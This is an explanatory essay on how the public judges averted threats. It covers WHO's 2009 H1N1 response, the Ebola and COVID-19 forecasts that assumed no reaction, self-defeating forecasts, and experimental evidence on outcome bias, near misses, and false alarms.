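At about the same time, Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter published an investigation in the medical journal *BMJ*. They found that three scientists who helped prepare WHO's 2004 guidance on pandemic drugs had received money from companies that made such drugs. The guidance encouraged governments to stockpile antivirals, and WHO published it without disclosing the payments.

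These were serious failings. Experts with such ties may give sound advice, but people who must act on it need to know about the ties. Wodarg's claim went much further, and the evidence for it was weak. Payments to experts who wrote a 2004 document do not show that anyone bought a decision in 2009. By then the virus had spread around the world, which was the criterion WHO applied, and governments had independent evidence of the spread from their own hospitals.

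Chan wrote to the *BMJ* that commercial interests had not entered her decision "for one second". WHO said it had kept the committee members' names secret to protect them from outside pressure. It promised to publish the names once the pandemic was over, and did so in August 2010. It also conceded that it needed stricter rules on conflicts of interest.

### What the official reviews concluded

WHO had by then asked a committee of outside experts to examine its conduct. The chairman was Harvey Fineberg, who had written the study of the 1976 programme with Neustadt. In its final report, published in May 2011, the committee found no evidence that companies had influenced or tried to influence WHO's decisions, and noted that critics had offered no direct evidence either.

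It was also quite critical of WHO, saying that it should have disclosed the committee's membership, lacked a consistent way to measure a pandemic's severity, and had handled the dispute about the definition of a pandemic badly. Its greatest concern, unlike Wodarg's, was that the world was "ill-prepared to respond to a severe influenza pandemic", which could put tens of millions of lives at risk (draft report, quoted in Medical Xpress, 2011). WHO had commissioned this review, which is a reason for some caution, but reviewers who wanted to protect WHO would probably have left much of this out.

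In Britain, Deirdre Hine, a former chief medical officer for Wales, reviewed the national response in 2010. She judged it "proportionate and effective", although it had cost about £1.2 billion. She thought ministers had expected too much of mathematical models in the early weeks, when little data was available for them. She recommended that future vaccine contracts include the right to cancel.

### Why 2009 is a poor example of successful prevention

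Vaccination came too late to turn a severe pandemic into a mild one, and none of the reviews shows that it did. In the United States, the main wave of infections peaked in late October 2009, a few weeks after the first vaccinations and while the vaccine was still scarce. Rebekah Borse and colleagues at the CDC estimated in 2013 that the American vaccination programme had prevented between 200 and 500 deaths. Since 12,470 people still died, by this estimate the programme reduced deaths by about 2–4%.

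Poland offers a rough comparison, because its government distrusted the manufacturers' contracts and bought no pandemic vaccine. It recorded about 180 deaths in a population of 38 million, fewer per person than Britain. Poland probably missed more deaths because it tested fewer people, so the figures do not show that it did better. But they also give no sign that vaccination spared its neighbours a catastrophe.

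Other measures had somewhat more effect. Mexico closed its schools for about two weeks in the spring, and Gerardo Chowell and colleagues (2011) estimated that the closures and other restrictions cut transmission by about a third while they lasted. But these measures did not make the virus less deadly to those who caught it, and its low death rate is the main reason the pandemic was milder than feared.

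The precautions also did some harm. In the United States, the 2009 vaccine caused about 1.6 extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome per million people vaccinated, roughly a sixth of the 1976 rate. The harm was worse in Europe. Researchers in Finland found that children and teenagers who had received GlaxoSmithKline's Pandemrix vaccine were about 13 times as likely as others to develop narcolepsy, a lifelong disorder that makes people fall asleep during the day. The vaccine caused roughly one case per 16,000 people vaccinated in that age group.

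A better defence is that the main decisions were reasonable when officials made them. Vaccine takes about five or six months to produce, so governments that wanted it by autumn had to order it by early summer. At that point the best published estimate suggested a pandemic like the one in 1957, and the 1918 pandemic had begun with a mild wave before the deadly one. Condemning the orders merely because the second wave was mild would be outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its result.

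This defence applies well to ordering vaccine in June, and to ordering two doses per person before trials had shown that one was enough. It does not excuse signing contracts without a right to cancel, since Britain had obtained that right from one of its suppliers. Nor does it cover what WHO said in 2010, when evidence that the pandemic was mild had been accumulating for months.

### The case for admitting that it was mild

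Sandman and Lanard agreed with WHO that the pandemic was real, and they called it bizarre to charge that it was fake. But they thought WHO had made the charge believable by refusing to concede what was true in the criticism. Long after the numbers were clear, WHO would not say that the pandemic had so far been mild. It never told the public that the death toll was on track to be far below its best case of 2 million.

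WHO's spokesman answered that WHO had always described the virus as causing "overwhelmingly mild disease". Sandman and Lanard say this is true but beside the point, because most cases are mild in every flu pandemic. In 1918 about 98% of those who fell ill recovered, and nobody calls that pandemic mild. In 2009 about 99.98% recovered, so a sick person's chance of dying was about a hundred times lower than in 1918.

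Sandman and Lanard recommend admitting what is true in a critic's case before disputing the rest. WHO could have said that the pandemic had been mild so far, that WHO had treated severity as relevant in the past, and that neither fact made the pandemic a fraud. Because it would not admit the second point, it could not use its best argument, which was that its older rules would have required it to declare a pandemic earlier. Sandman and Lanard think health officials find such admissions harder than companies do, because officials are convinced of their own good intentions and journalists seldom challenge them until a scandal breaks.

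WHO had reasons to hesitate. A later wave could have been worse, and people in poor countries were at greater risk than the early figures from rich countries suggested. Calling the disease mild might also have discouraged young adults and pregnant women from getting a vaccine they had good reason to want, and the word poorly described a disease that killed so many people under 65. But WHO could have explained all this and still admitted that the death toll was far lower than it had feared.

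Sandman and Lanard offer no measurements showing that candour would have preserved trust, and Britain's experience suggests that its effect may be limited. The British government publicly cut its worst-case estimate twice in three months, much as Sandman and Lanard would have advised, but many people still remember the original figure of 65,000 deaths.

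## Ebola and COVID-19 forecasts that changed behaviour

The best-known forecasts of Ebola in 2014 and COVID-19 in 2020 projected what would happen if governments did nothing, and their publishers hoped that governments would act to prevent it. They look like pure cases of Merton's self-defeating prophecy. Because each forecast assumed that nobody would react, the final count of cases or deaths does not test it directly. Better evidence comes from when each epidemic began to decline, what people were doing by then, and whether the model's assumptions were right.

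### The forecast of 1.4 million Ebola cases

Ebola spreads through the body fluids of people who are ill with it or have died of it. By the end of August 2014, West African countries had reported 3,685 cases. *Ebola and Its Control in Liberia, 2014–2015* (Nyenswah, Kateh and colleagues, 2016) reports that Liberia's few treatment units were turning patients away, and that some died in the streets.

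On 23 September the CDC released *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, a forecast for Liberia and Sierra Leone by Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues. Their spreadsheet model sorted patients into three groups: those in treatment units, those at home or in the community with some protection for others, and those at home without effective isolation. A patient in a treatment unit infected fewer than one other person on average, so the epidemic would shrink if enough patients left the third group.

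Cases were doubling every 15–20 days in Liberia and every 30–40 days in Sierra Leone. Meltzer and colleagues extended these trends to 20 January 2015, assuming no further interventions and no changes in behaviour such as safer burials, and projected 550,000 cases. To allow for unreported cases, they compared the number of hospital beds their model predicted would be in use on one day in August with experts' estimate for that day. This gave a correction factor of 2.5, which raised the total to 1.4 million, more than one in eight people in the two countries.

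In the same paper, Meltzer and colleagues projected that the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January if about 70% of patients were in treatment units or otherwise isolated by late December. They estimated that each month of delay would roughly triple the number of daily cases at the peak. They also wrote that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" as the promised help arrived.

The epidemic ended in 2016 with 28,616 recorded infections and 11,310 deaths, according to *Spatial model of Ebola outbreaks contained by behavior change*. Comparing those infections with the forecast of 1.4 million exaggerates the error, because only the forecast includes unreported cases. Without unreported cases, the forecast was 550,000, while about 21,200 cases had been reported by January 2015, according to Popular Science's *Why The Ebola Epidemic Is (So Far) Less Devastating Than Scientists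 Predicted*. The forecast was still about 26 times too high, even though the reported count includes Guinea and the forecast did not.

### How much of the gap the response explains

The CDC tried to measure how many Ebola cases were averted in Liberia by isolating patients. The original model had projected about 23,000 reported cases there by 31 October without further action, and the country reported 6,525. Washington and Meltzer (2015), in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, adjusted the model until it matched the real case counts. They then reran it with no patients isolated from 23 September onwards. This produced about 9,100 extra cases, which they counted as cases averted.

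Those 9,100 cases are a little over half of the gap. Adding them to the model's estimate of actual cases gives only about 15,300 with nobody isolated. The original forecast was 23,000, even though it assumed that some patients would be isolated. So nearly half of the gap must come from changes before 23 September or from errors in the first model.

The figure of 9,100 is also uncertain. Washington and Meltzer estimated the share of patients isolated by adjusting it until their model fitted the data, so they would have attributed to isolation any fall in cases that had another cause. Their best fit put 35% of patients in community care centres or similar settings, yet Nyenswah and colleagues report that fewer than ten of the 80 or more planned centres operated. Most of that 35% must therefore represent families and neighbourhoods that kept away from the sick and accepted safe burials.

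The timing suggests that Liberians had begun to control the epidemic before the forecast appeared. In Lofa County, an early centre of the outbreak, new cases peaked in the week of 18–24 August. In *The impact of control strategies and behavioural changes*, Funk, Ciglenecki and colleagues (2017) found that treatment beds there had increased from 10 to about 100 by mid-August, and that the share of patients seeking care roughly doubled during the outbreak. They concluded that both changes helped end the outbreak.

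*Evidence for Declining Numbers of Ebola Cases* (Nyenswah, Westercamp and colleagues, 2014) reported that burial teams in the county containing Liberia's capital, Monrovia, collected the most bodies in the week of 15 September. People who died that week had mostly caught the virus at least two weeks earlier, so infections in the capital had probably begun to fall by early September. Cases nationwide peaked in early October, still before much of the new foreign aid had arrived.

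The forecast helped bring in aid. *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, by the CDC modellers Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues, reports that officials used the forecast to recommend a rapid increase in aid, and that ten countries had supplied about $2.2 billion by March 2015. However, President Obama had announced the dispatch of American troops a week before the forecast was published, so its publication cannot explain that decision, although officials were already using the model by then.

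Much of this help reached Liberia too late. The American military built 11 treatment units there, which treated 28 Ebola patients in total, and nine of them treated none, according to Stars and Stripes' *11 US Ebola treatment centers treated only 28 patients*. In WGBH's *What Should Liberia Do With Its Empty Ebola Treatment Units* (2015), Tolbert Nyenswah, who led Liberia's response, defended the decision to build them, saying that Liberia had wanted them when construction began. Foreign help had more time to work in Sierra Leone, where the epidemic peaked later. Funk and colleagues cite an estimate that hospital beds there prevented more than 50,000 cases.

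Other models overshot too. Chretien's *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* reviewed 22 forecasts that assumed no additional response, and 18 of them were too high. The average error grew by 29% with each extra week forecast. It was 90% lower in models that restrained the growth of future cases, for example by assuming that transmission would gradually weaken. WHO forecast only about six weeks ahead and did much better than the CDC. According to The Economist's *Predictions with a purpose*, WHO predicted more than 20,000 cases by November, and there were about 13,000.

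The correction for unreported cases was a smaller problem. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) explains that the agency lowered it in January 2015 from 2.5 to 1.5 for Liberia and 2.0 for Sierra Leone. But the original factor of 2.5 assumed that 40% of cases were reported, which is within the 33% to 83% range of published estimates given by Dalziel, Lau and colleagues (2018) in *Unreported cases in the 2014-2016 Ebola epidemic*. The larger mistake was to assume nearly five months of unchecked growth from the August data. Meltzer and colleagues had themselves suggested that three months might be a more appropriate limit.

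The epidemic was smaller than forecast, partly because people prevented some of the cases and partly because the forecast was too high. In Liberia, the people who did most to prevent cases were mostly not reacting to the forecast.

### Imperial College's forecast for COVID-19

On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London published projections for Britain and the United States in *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020). The team estimated that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others, that 81% of the population would eventually catch the virus, and that about 0.9% of those infected would die. Multiplying the last two figures by Great Britain's population of about 65 million gives about 470,000 deaths. The full simulation, which also modelled households, schools and workplaces, gave 510,000.

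That figure was for an epidemic without any control measures or spontaneous changes in behaviour, which the report called "unlikely". The report also gave results for two kinds of response. "Mitigation" meant isolating the sick, quarantining their households and shielding people over 70. "Suppression" added distancing for everyone and school and university closures, switched on and off according to the number of patients in intensive care.

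| Assumption | Deaths in Great Britain | Deaths in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes anything | 510,000 | 2.2 million |
| Best mitigation policy | about 250,000 | 1.1–1.2 million |
| Suppression with all measures, over two years | 8,700–39,000 | not given |

The range for suppression depends on how early the government starts the measures. The report warned that distancing would be needed for about two-thirds of the time until a vaccine was available. Britain ordered people to stay at home a week after the report was published.

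Critics soon compared these figures with actual deaths. On 25 March Neil Ferguson, who led the team, told a parliamentary committee that British deaths might stay below 20,000, and some commentators took this as a retreat from 510,000. But the lower number assumed a lockdown, and the report had already given similar figures for suppression. The lower number proved too optimistic, as British hospitals alone had recorded 20,000 deaths by late April.

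By the summer of 2022 the United Kingdom had recorded about 200,000 COVID-19 deaths and the United States more than a million. These totals also cannot show that the figures in the top row of the table were wrong, because both countries had imposed restrictions and later vaccinated most adults.

The model's assumptions are easier to test. In the summer of 2020, another Imperial team tested about 100,000 people in England for antibodies and found that about 6% had been infected. It estimated that 0.9% of infected people had died, the rate Ferguson's team had assumed. The first wave was much smaller than the forecast because most people had avoided infection, not because the virus was less deadly than expected. If most of the population had caught it before there was a vaccine, several hundred thousand people would probably have died.

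Germany's experience supports the same conclusion. After Christian Drosten complained of the "prevention paradox" in April 2020, the phrase became common in German newspapers and talk shows. Germany had recorded about 9,500 deaths by the end of September. Six months later, after a winter in which the virus spread much more widely, it had recorded about 76,000, which shows that Germans had not been safe from the virus in the spring.

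### Laws, voluntary caution and Sweden

None of this shows that lockdowns kept people from catching the virus. The German economist Stefan Homburg pointed out that official estimates showed each infected person already infecting only about one other before the national ban on meeting in groups began on 23 March 2020. Defenders of the restrictions replied that German authorities had cancelled large events and closed schools by then. Many people had also begun keeping their distance without an order.

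A later Imperial study estimated that restrictions had prevented about 3.1 million deaths in 11 European countries by early May (Wighton, *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths*). But its model allowed transmission to change only on the dates when governments introduced measures. If people became more careful at about the same time, the model counted the effect of their caution as an effect of those measures.

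The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson tried to separate the effect of legal restrictions from that of voluntary caution by comparing American businesses on either side of boundaries between places with different rules. Customer visits fell by 60%, and they attributed only 7 percentage points of that to legal restrictions. However, they measured visits rather than infections, and the official warning that accompanies an order may also frighten people the order doesn't cover.

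Sweden offers a rough comparison group. It kept most shops, restaurants and schools for younger children open and relied largely on advice, although it banned gatherings of more than 50 people and visits to care homes. In April 2020, Jasmine Gardner and colleagues adapted Imperial's approach to Sweden and forecast about 96,000 deaths by July under the country's existing policy, but Sweden recorded about 5,500.

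This is a more serious failure than the gap between 510,000 and Britain's actual deaths, because Sweden's government broadly kept to the policy that the forecast assumed. The modellers had greatly underestimated how much people would change their behaviour without being forced. Bank data analysed by Asger Lau Andersen and colleagues support this. In the early weeks of the pandemic, spending fell by about 25% in Sweden and 29% in Denmark, which had closed much of its economy by law.

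By the end of 2020, Sweden had about four times as many COVID-19 deaths per person as Denmark and ten times as many as Norway. Supporters of lockdowns cite this as proof that laws saved lives. Their opponents answer that over the three years to 2022, Sweden had one of the lowest rates of excess deaths in Europe. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the laws, because travellers brought many infections to Stockholm from the Alps early on, Sweden tightened its rules the following winter, and vaccines later protected people in all these countries.

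The Swedish evidence suggests that voluntary caution and fairly mild rules were enough to prevent most of the deaths in forecasts that assumed nobody would change their behaviour. Stricter or earlier measures may well have prevented many of the rest until vaccines arrived. Someone who thinks the lockdowns were unnecessary can therefore accept that the virus was as dangerous as Ferguson's team thought.

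### How a public forecast can still be right

A public forecast can be accurate even if people react to it. A forecaster who knows how they will react can often find a number that will still be correct after they have heard it. In 1954 Herbert Simon showed this for election polls, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed it for economic predictions.

Suppose that a disease would harm 60% of a town if nobody took precautions, and that people take more precautions when they hear a higher forecast. The share harmed is

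0.6 − 0.5 × forecast.

If the forecaster announces 0.6, people react and the share harmed is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, so the forecast looks twice as high as it should have been. If the forecaster then announces 0.3 the next time, people relax and the share rises to 0.45. But if the forecaster announces 0.4, the share harmed is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, as predicted. Setting the forecast f equal to the outcome gives this number: f = 0.6 − 0.5f, so 1.5f = 0.6 and f = 0.4.

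Mathematicians call such a number a fixed point. A reader's comment on the blog post *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* explains why one usually exists. On a graph with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from 0 to 1, accurate forecasts lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. The line showing the outcome after people react to each forecast starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge and ends on or below it at the right edge. If the line has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

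The result fails if the reaction jumps suddenly at some forecast level, as governments' reactions often do. For example, a government might close everything when the forecast is 0.5 or higher, which cuts the harm to 0.1, and otherwise do nothing, which leaves the harm at 0.6. Every forecast below 0.5 would then turn out too low, and every forecast of 0.5 or higher would turn out too high.

A forecaster must also know how large the reaction will be. Martin Meltzer, who led the CDC's Ebola modelling, said this was why his model left out new interventions. He explains in Scientific American's *Ebola Infections Fewer Than Predicted by Disease Models* that adding 100 treatment units to a model takes two lines of code, but building them and making sure they work is much harder.

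Even when an accurate forecast is possible, a different one may do more good. In the example, the accurate forecast leaves 40% of the town harmed, announcing 0.6 leaves 30%, and announcing 1.0 leaves 10%. A forecaster who cares only about saving lives therefore has a reason to exaggerate, at least until people notice and stop listening. Ferguson, who also worked on WHO's Ebola response, told The Economist that one purpose of the grim projections was "to wake up the world". According to The Economist, WHO officials warned of up to 10,000 new Ebola cases a week when the epidemic had already levelled off at about 1,000. The magazine suspected that such predictions were meant to keep Ebola in the news.

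### Saying what the forecast assumes

A forecaster can avoid this choice by publishing two numbers, which in the example would be "60% if nobody takes precautions" and "40% with the precautions we expect". People can see from the first why they should act, and from the second what will probably happen. The CDC and Imperial College both published conditional forecasts of this kind, with one result for no further action and others that assumed a response.

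The figures for a response are easier to check than the figure for no action, because once people act, a careless forecaster can always say that the no-action condition was not met. In one CDC scenario, Liberia began to isolate more patients on 23 September, and reported cases there still peaked at 1,335 a day. In reality, Liberia, Guinea and Sierra Leone together had only about 1,000 a week when the epidemic levelled off. Liberia isolated patients faster than this scenario assumed, which explains some of the difference, but a gap this large also suggests that Ebola spread too easily in the model.

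The larger practical problem is that people overlook the condition attached to a forecast. CDC's *Questions and Answers* on the September forecast puts the words "without additional interventions or changes in community behavior" before the number. The CDC's director, Tom Frieden, also said in a statement that the estimates did not account for action taken since August. Yet *CDC Statements On MMWR Ebola Estimates* (2014), a blog post from the following day, quotes the headline "CDC estimates 1.4 million Ebola cases by Jan" and notes that the caveats generally came much further down the page.

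Other reports replaced the condition with the phrase "worst-case scenario", as Sheridan (2014) did in the opening sentence of a news story. This is better than no qualification, but it changes the meaning. A worst case sounds like what could happen with bad luck, whatever people do, while the CDC was describing the result of a choice. Readers who took the forecast as a worst case could reasonably conclude in January that the CDC had been far too gloomy, and would have had no reason to think that anyone's actions had made a difference.

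These individual examples do not show how often reporters drop the condition or how many readers overlook it when it is there. Some reporters do keep it. Oman Observer's *Sobering COVID-19 study prompted UK to toughen approach* says half a million people could have died in Britain "with no mitigating measures at all", then gives the figure of 250,000 for the government's earlier plan.

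## How people judge threats that did not arrive

John Quiggin and Martyn Thomas both think the public remembers Y2K as a false alarm, but neither has survey evidence for this. The death threats Christian Drosten received and Matt Walsh's remark about the ozone layer are anecdotes too. They show that some people wrongly conclude a warning was exaggerated when no disaster follows, but not that most people do.

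Researchers could test for the prevention paradox directly by describing the same threat to two groups and telling both that no disaster followed. One group would hear that people had taken effective precautions, and the other that nobody had done anything. Both groups would then rate how serious the threat had been. People who reason correctly should lower their estimate of the threat a lot if nobody acted, and hardly at all if the precautions were effective. People who fall for the paradox would lower it about equally in both groups.

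Experiments like this are rare, and some of the boldest claims rest on argument alone. *Mechanics of Pandemics* (2026) calls the paradox "structurally inevitable" because the conditions that make measures necessary also separate people's own experience from the real risk. The paper's formula implies that acting one generation of infections earlier means about 63% fewer cases at that point if each patient infects two others, and 86% fewer if each infects three. The earlier the authorities act, the fewer people will know anyone who fell ill. That makes it easy to conclude that the threat was exaggerated, but we can't tell from this how many people do.

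### Experiments since 2020

Amemiya, Heyman and Walker (2024), in *Calculated Comparisons*, came fairly close to the direct test. They told 240 Americans, half students and half adults recruited online, about a new virus in five places. Only Hawaii introduced a set of health measures, and its cases began falling immediately. Of the other four places, two were American states and two were islands. Cases kept rising in one pair and fell without any measures in the other. Participants read that scientists considered one pair the better comparison for Hawaii. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was that the measures had caused the fall in Hawaii.

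All the participants could see the results for all five places. Students and adults both gave an average rating of 75 when the story emphasised the places where cases kept rising. When it emphasised the places where cases fell anyway, the average was 52 among students and 40 among adults.

In a second study, another 240 people imagined being politicians who supported or opposed the measures and chose which results to show on the evening news. They tended to choose the comparison that suited their side.

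The first study is mildly encouraging. When participants explained their ratings, about half mentioned the comparison places that the story emphasised, and fewer than a fifth looked only at what had happened in Hawaii. So people can use a comparison group when given one, although they are easily steered towards a convenient one. But the study had no group that read only about Hawaii, which is closer to how most people experience a quiet outcome. The virus had also visibly spread before the measures began, so nobody had reason to doubt it was real.

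In *Natural Disasters and the Intangibility of Risk Reduction*, Fletcher, Cherry and Loewenstein studied prevention using a laboratory game in which players could pay to reduce one source of risk but not another. Players paid more in later rounds when they could see that their payments had prevented a loss, and less after a loss from an unknown source. The work is still in progress, but it suggests that people value prevention if they can see it succeed.

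Evidence that a disaster was narrowly avoided can also backfire. Roese, Mackin and colleagues (2025), in *When are leaders blamed for bad events that never happened?*, asked 1,927 Americans about imagined catastrophes, such as a nuclear attack, that had not happened under Donald Trump or Joe Biden. Participants blamed a president more when they were told the catastrophe had nearly happened, especially if they opposed him. They did not favour their own side when asked about praise for catastrophes that had not happened, according to Kellogg Insight's *When Disaster Almost Strikes, Who Takes the Heat?* (2026). An official who defends a precaution by showing how close a disaster came may therefore be blamed for the near miss.

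Ordinary surveys cannot settle whether successful precautions make a threat look exaggerated. *Experience and Health-Related Behavior in Times of the Corona Crisis in Germany* reports a survey of 570 people during the pandemic. From the third week, participants reported taking fewer precautions and came to see the pandemic as less severe. This fits Drosten's complaint, but it may also reflect tiredness or a real change in the danger.

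People who feel safer after taking precautions can be right. *Would Older Adults Perform Preventive Practices in the Post-COVID-19 Era?* cites a study of a livestock epidemic in which people who increased their precautions later saw their own risk as lower. A survey that measures only worry can't distinguish people who think the danger was never real from people who think it is under control. Researchers would also need to ask how bad people think things would have been without the precautions.

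People also misremember their own earlier views. In March and April 2020, researchers asked 778 Americans how strictly the government should fight the coronavirus. *Hindsight bias causally decreases trust in government* reports that by April, at the peak of the first wave, participants wrongly believed they had already wanted strict measures in March, and that this error made them trust the government less. When a threat does not arrive, the same bias might make people remember that they had never been worried, but this experiment took place during a disaster and cannot confirm that.

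### Judging a decision by its result

The evidence for outcome bias is much stronger, even when people learn nothing new about the risk from the result. The classic experiments are in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988). In one case, an operation could relieve a man's heart disease pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it killed 8% of patients. His physician decided to go ahead. Twenty students rated the decision on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the odds were identical.

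Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether a decision's result should affect its rating, and seven said it should not. Those seven still gave higher ratings to decisions that had turned out well.

The finding came from only twenty students, but it has since been replicated. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart operation case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one result. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. In this study, though, most participants thought the result should count. Only 44 said it should not, and they also showed the bias.

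Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments is closer to the prevention paradox, because it includes cases where someone plays safe and then learns that he did not need to. A man can take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, and he learns the gamble's result either way. Forty people rated the quality of his thinking on a scale from −30 to 30.

| What he chose | How the gamble came out | Average rating |
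|---|---|---|
| The gamble | He won $300 | 7.5 |
| The gamble | He won nothing | −6.5 |
| The certain $200 | He would have won $300 | 9.3 |
| The certain $200 | He would have won nothing | 15.1 |

Participants rated caution lower when it turned out to be unnecessary (9.3 rather than 15.1), but they still approved of it and rated it higher than a gamble that had paid off. Losing the gamble lowered the man's rating by 14 points, compared with about 6 for needless caution. Across all the gambles in the experiment, a bad result affected ratings about twice as much when the person had taken the greater risk. This fits Quiggin's view that fear of blame drove the overspending on Y2K.

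A medical case in the same paper is stronger evidence against the idea that people scorn needless precautions. A woman has a 5% chance of cancer, and she and her physician have agreed to treat it immediately only if the chance reaches 20%. The available X-ray cannot raise it above about 17%, so the test is pointless. Yet even after learning that the woman did not have cancer, 41 participants rated a physician who ordered the test higher on average (16.8) than one who did not (−1.0).

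These participants knew the odds, and in the gambles they also knew what would have happened otherwise. When a threat does not arrive in real life, people often know neither, so they can reasonably treat the outcome as evidence about the risk. The experiments show that people give outcomes too much weight, but not that a single quiet outcome turns approval of a precaution into contempt.

People may also object more to a mistake once it has happened. *People Endorse Harsher Policies in Principle Than in Practice* reports six experiments with 3,484 Americans, who were more willing to accept that a policy would make some errors before those errors occurred than afterwards. The policies concerned punishments and rewards, but people may react to public health measures in the same way. People who agree that it is better to be safe than sorry may still resent a precaution that turns out to have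 been unnecessary.

### Near misses

Some threats that turn out milder than feared are near misses, dangers that could easily have ended in disaster but by chance did not.

*Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) reports that people who read that their home had escaped damage in earlier storms were less likely to say they would buy flood insurance. This was true of both the general public and people with a special interest in risk and natural disasters.

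In a second study, Dillon and colleagues gave participants the statistical chance of damage from a hurricane and asked whether they would evacuate. Information about a near miss still made people less willing to leave. This reaction can be reasonable when the odds are unknown, because a house that has survived several storms may well be sturdier than average. But these participants already knew the odds, so they should have learned little from an earlier escape.

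The details of a near miss strongly affect how people respond to the next threat. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) distinguishes between near misses that people see as disasters that did not occur and those they see as disasters that almost happened. People whose house is undamaged by a storm tend to take more risks next time, but they tend to take more precautions if a tree crushed their neighbour's car. The researchers found this pattern for household evacuation, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling.

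The same lucky escape can make people bolder or more careful, depending on whether they can see a trace of the harm. A precaution that works perfectly may leave no trace. Ozone scientists, however, could point to the hole over Antarctica, which may be one reason governments kept tightening the Montreal Protocol before anyone could have seen its benefits.

Most of these choices are about imaginary storms, and people facing a real one can watch the weather and ask their neighbours. But the effect appears in several settings and among people with relevant expertise, which makes it one of the better-supported findings in this area.

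### What voters reward

Elections offer evidence about real behaviour. In a 2009 article in the *American Political Science Review*, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared disaster spending in American counties with the results of presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the federal government had spent more on disaster relief, but made no measurable gain where it had spent more on preparedness.

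Healy and Malhotra also used losses in later years to estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in future damage. Over roughly the same period, the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and less than $200 million on preparedness.

The $15 estimate is uncertain because places that prepare well may differ from others in ways that also reduce damage. The National Institute of Building Sciences estimated the benefits of federal mitigation grants project by project, at $4 per dollar in 2005 and $6 in a later study. Even at $4 per dollar, the government was neglecting a good investment.

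Political scientists often cite this as evidence that voters undervalue prevention. They are probably right, but this is not quite the prevention paradox, in which people notice a precaution and decide it was unnecessary. Many of these voters had probably never heard of the preparedness grants, whereas a relief cheque is hard to miss. In *The Curse of Intangibility*, Fletcher and Cherry make much the same argument as Alex Tabarrok about missing political credit, using the 2025 Los Angeles fires and falling vaccination rates as examples.

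Living through a disaster does not seem to correct this. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) reports on a survey of more than 2,500 Americans by Michael Bechtel and a colleague. People with medium or high exposure to disasters, such as those in hurricane zones, were no more willing than others to support spending on preparedness, although the researchers had expected them to be. Bechtel has argued that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from at least $125 billion to $7 billion, according to Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021). Part of the difficulty is that voters cannot check a claim like that.

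People can also overvalue prevention. *Preferences for Prevention* (2023) reports an experiment with real money in which participants assumed that expensive disasters must be expensive to prevent, even when the researchers told them otherwise. They therefore spent too little on preventing small disasters and too much on preventing large ones that were cheap to prevent. The public may likewise support spending more than is needed to prevent a potential catastrophe, at least beforehand.

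### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy raises so many false alarms that nobody comes when the wolf is real. The New Republic's *Worst-Case Scenarios* makes a similar point about people who can easily recall officials exaggerating a risk, and calls this a serious problem for some citizens of New Orleans. Researchers have looked for this cry-wolf effect mostly in responses to weather warnings, and their results conflict.

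The strongest evidence comes from tornadoes. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but the rate varies from place to place. In 2009 Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared these rates with casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where recent warnings had been wrong more often, after allowing for other differences such as storm strength. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate, a fairly typical difference between areas, was associated with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries.

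Simmons and Sutter could not observe whether people ignored the warnings. Joseph Ripberger and colleagues provided some evidence on this in 2015 with a large survey in a tornado-prone region. People who thought that warnings were often wrong trusted the National Weather Service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take shelter. The researchers also compared the answers with official records and found that people's opinions of the warnings partly reflected how accurate local warnings had been.

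By contrast, JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether residents took shelter. Residents generally thought warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates did not correlate with the local record. This suggests that they had not noticed many of the false alarms, and so had little reason to lose trust in the warnings.

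Hurricane evacuations also showed little sign of the effect. In 1996 many people on the South Carolina coast left home before Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Less than two months later, as Hurricane Fran approached, they had to decide again whether to leave. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter expected the unnecessary evacuation to make people reluctant. According to Crisis Response Journal's *How near misses*, Dow and Cutter found no cry-wolf effect, and the earlier evacuation played only a minor part in people's decisions about Fran.

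In a laboratory study published in 2015, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked participants to decide each night whether to pay for salt on a town's roads or risk a large penalty if the roads froze. A computer program advised them, and the researchers varied its rate of false alarms between groups. Very high and very low rates both led to worse decisions. Lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference, but adding the probability of frost to the forecast led participants to follow the advice more often and make better decisions.

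These results conflict less than they seem to. South Carolina residents had been through one needless evacuation, while people in some tornado-prone areas have had years of mostly false warnings. LeClerc and Joslyn's results suggest that only a large difference in the false-alarm rate changes behaviour. A small effect on each person's response could also be hard to detect in a survey but still show up in national casualty figures.

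South Carolinians could also see on television where Hurricane Bertha had gone. North Carolina served as a comparison group, so it was easy to conclude that the forecasters had been right about the danger and wrong about the place. A family in its basement learns much less when a tornado warning expires and nothing has happened. Giving the chance as a percentage probably helps for a similar reason. Someone told there is a 30% chance of frost can wake to a warm morning without concluding that the forecaster was wrong.

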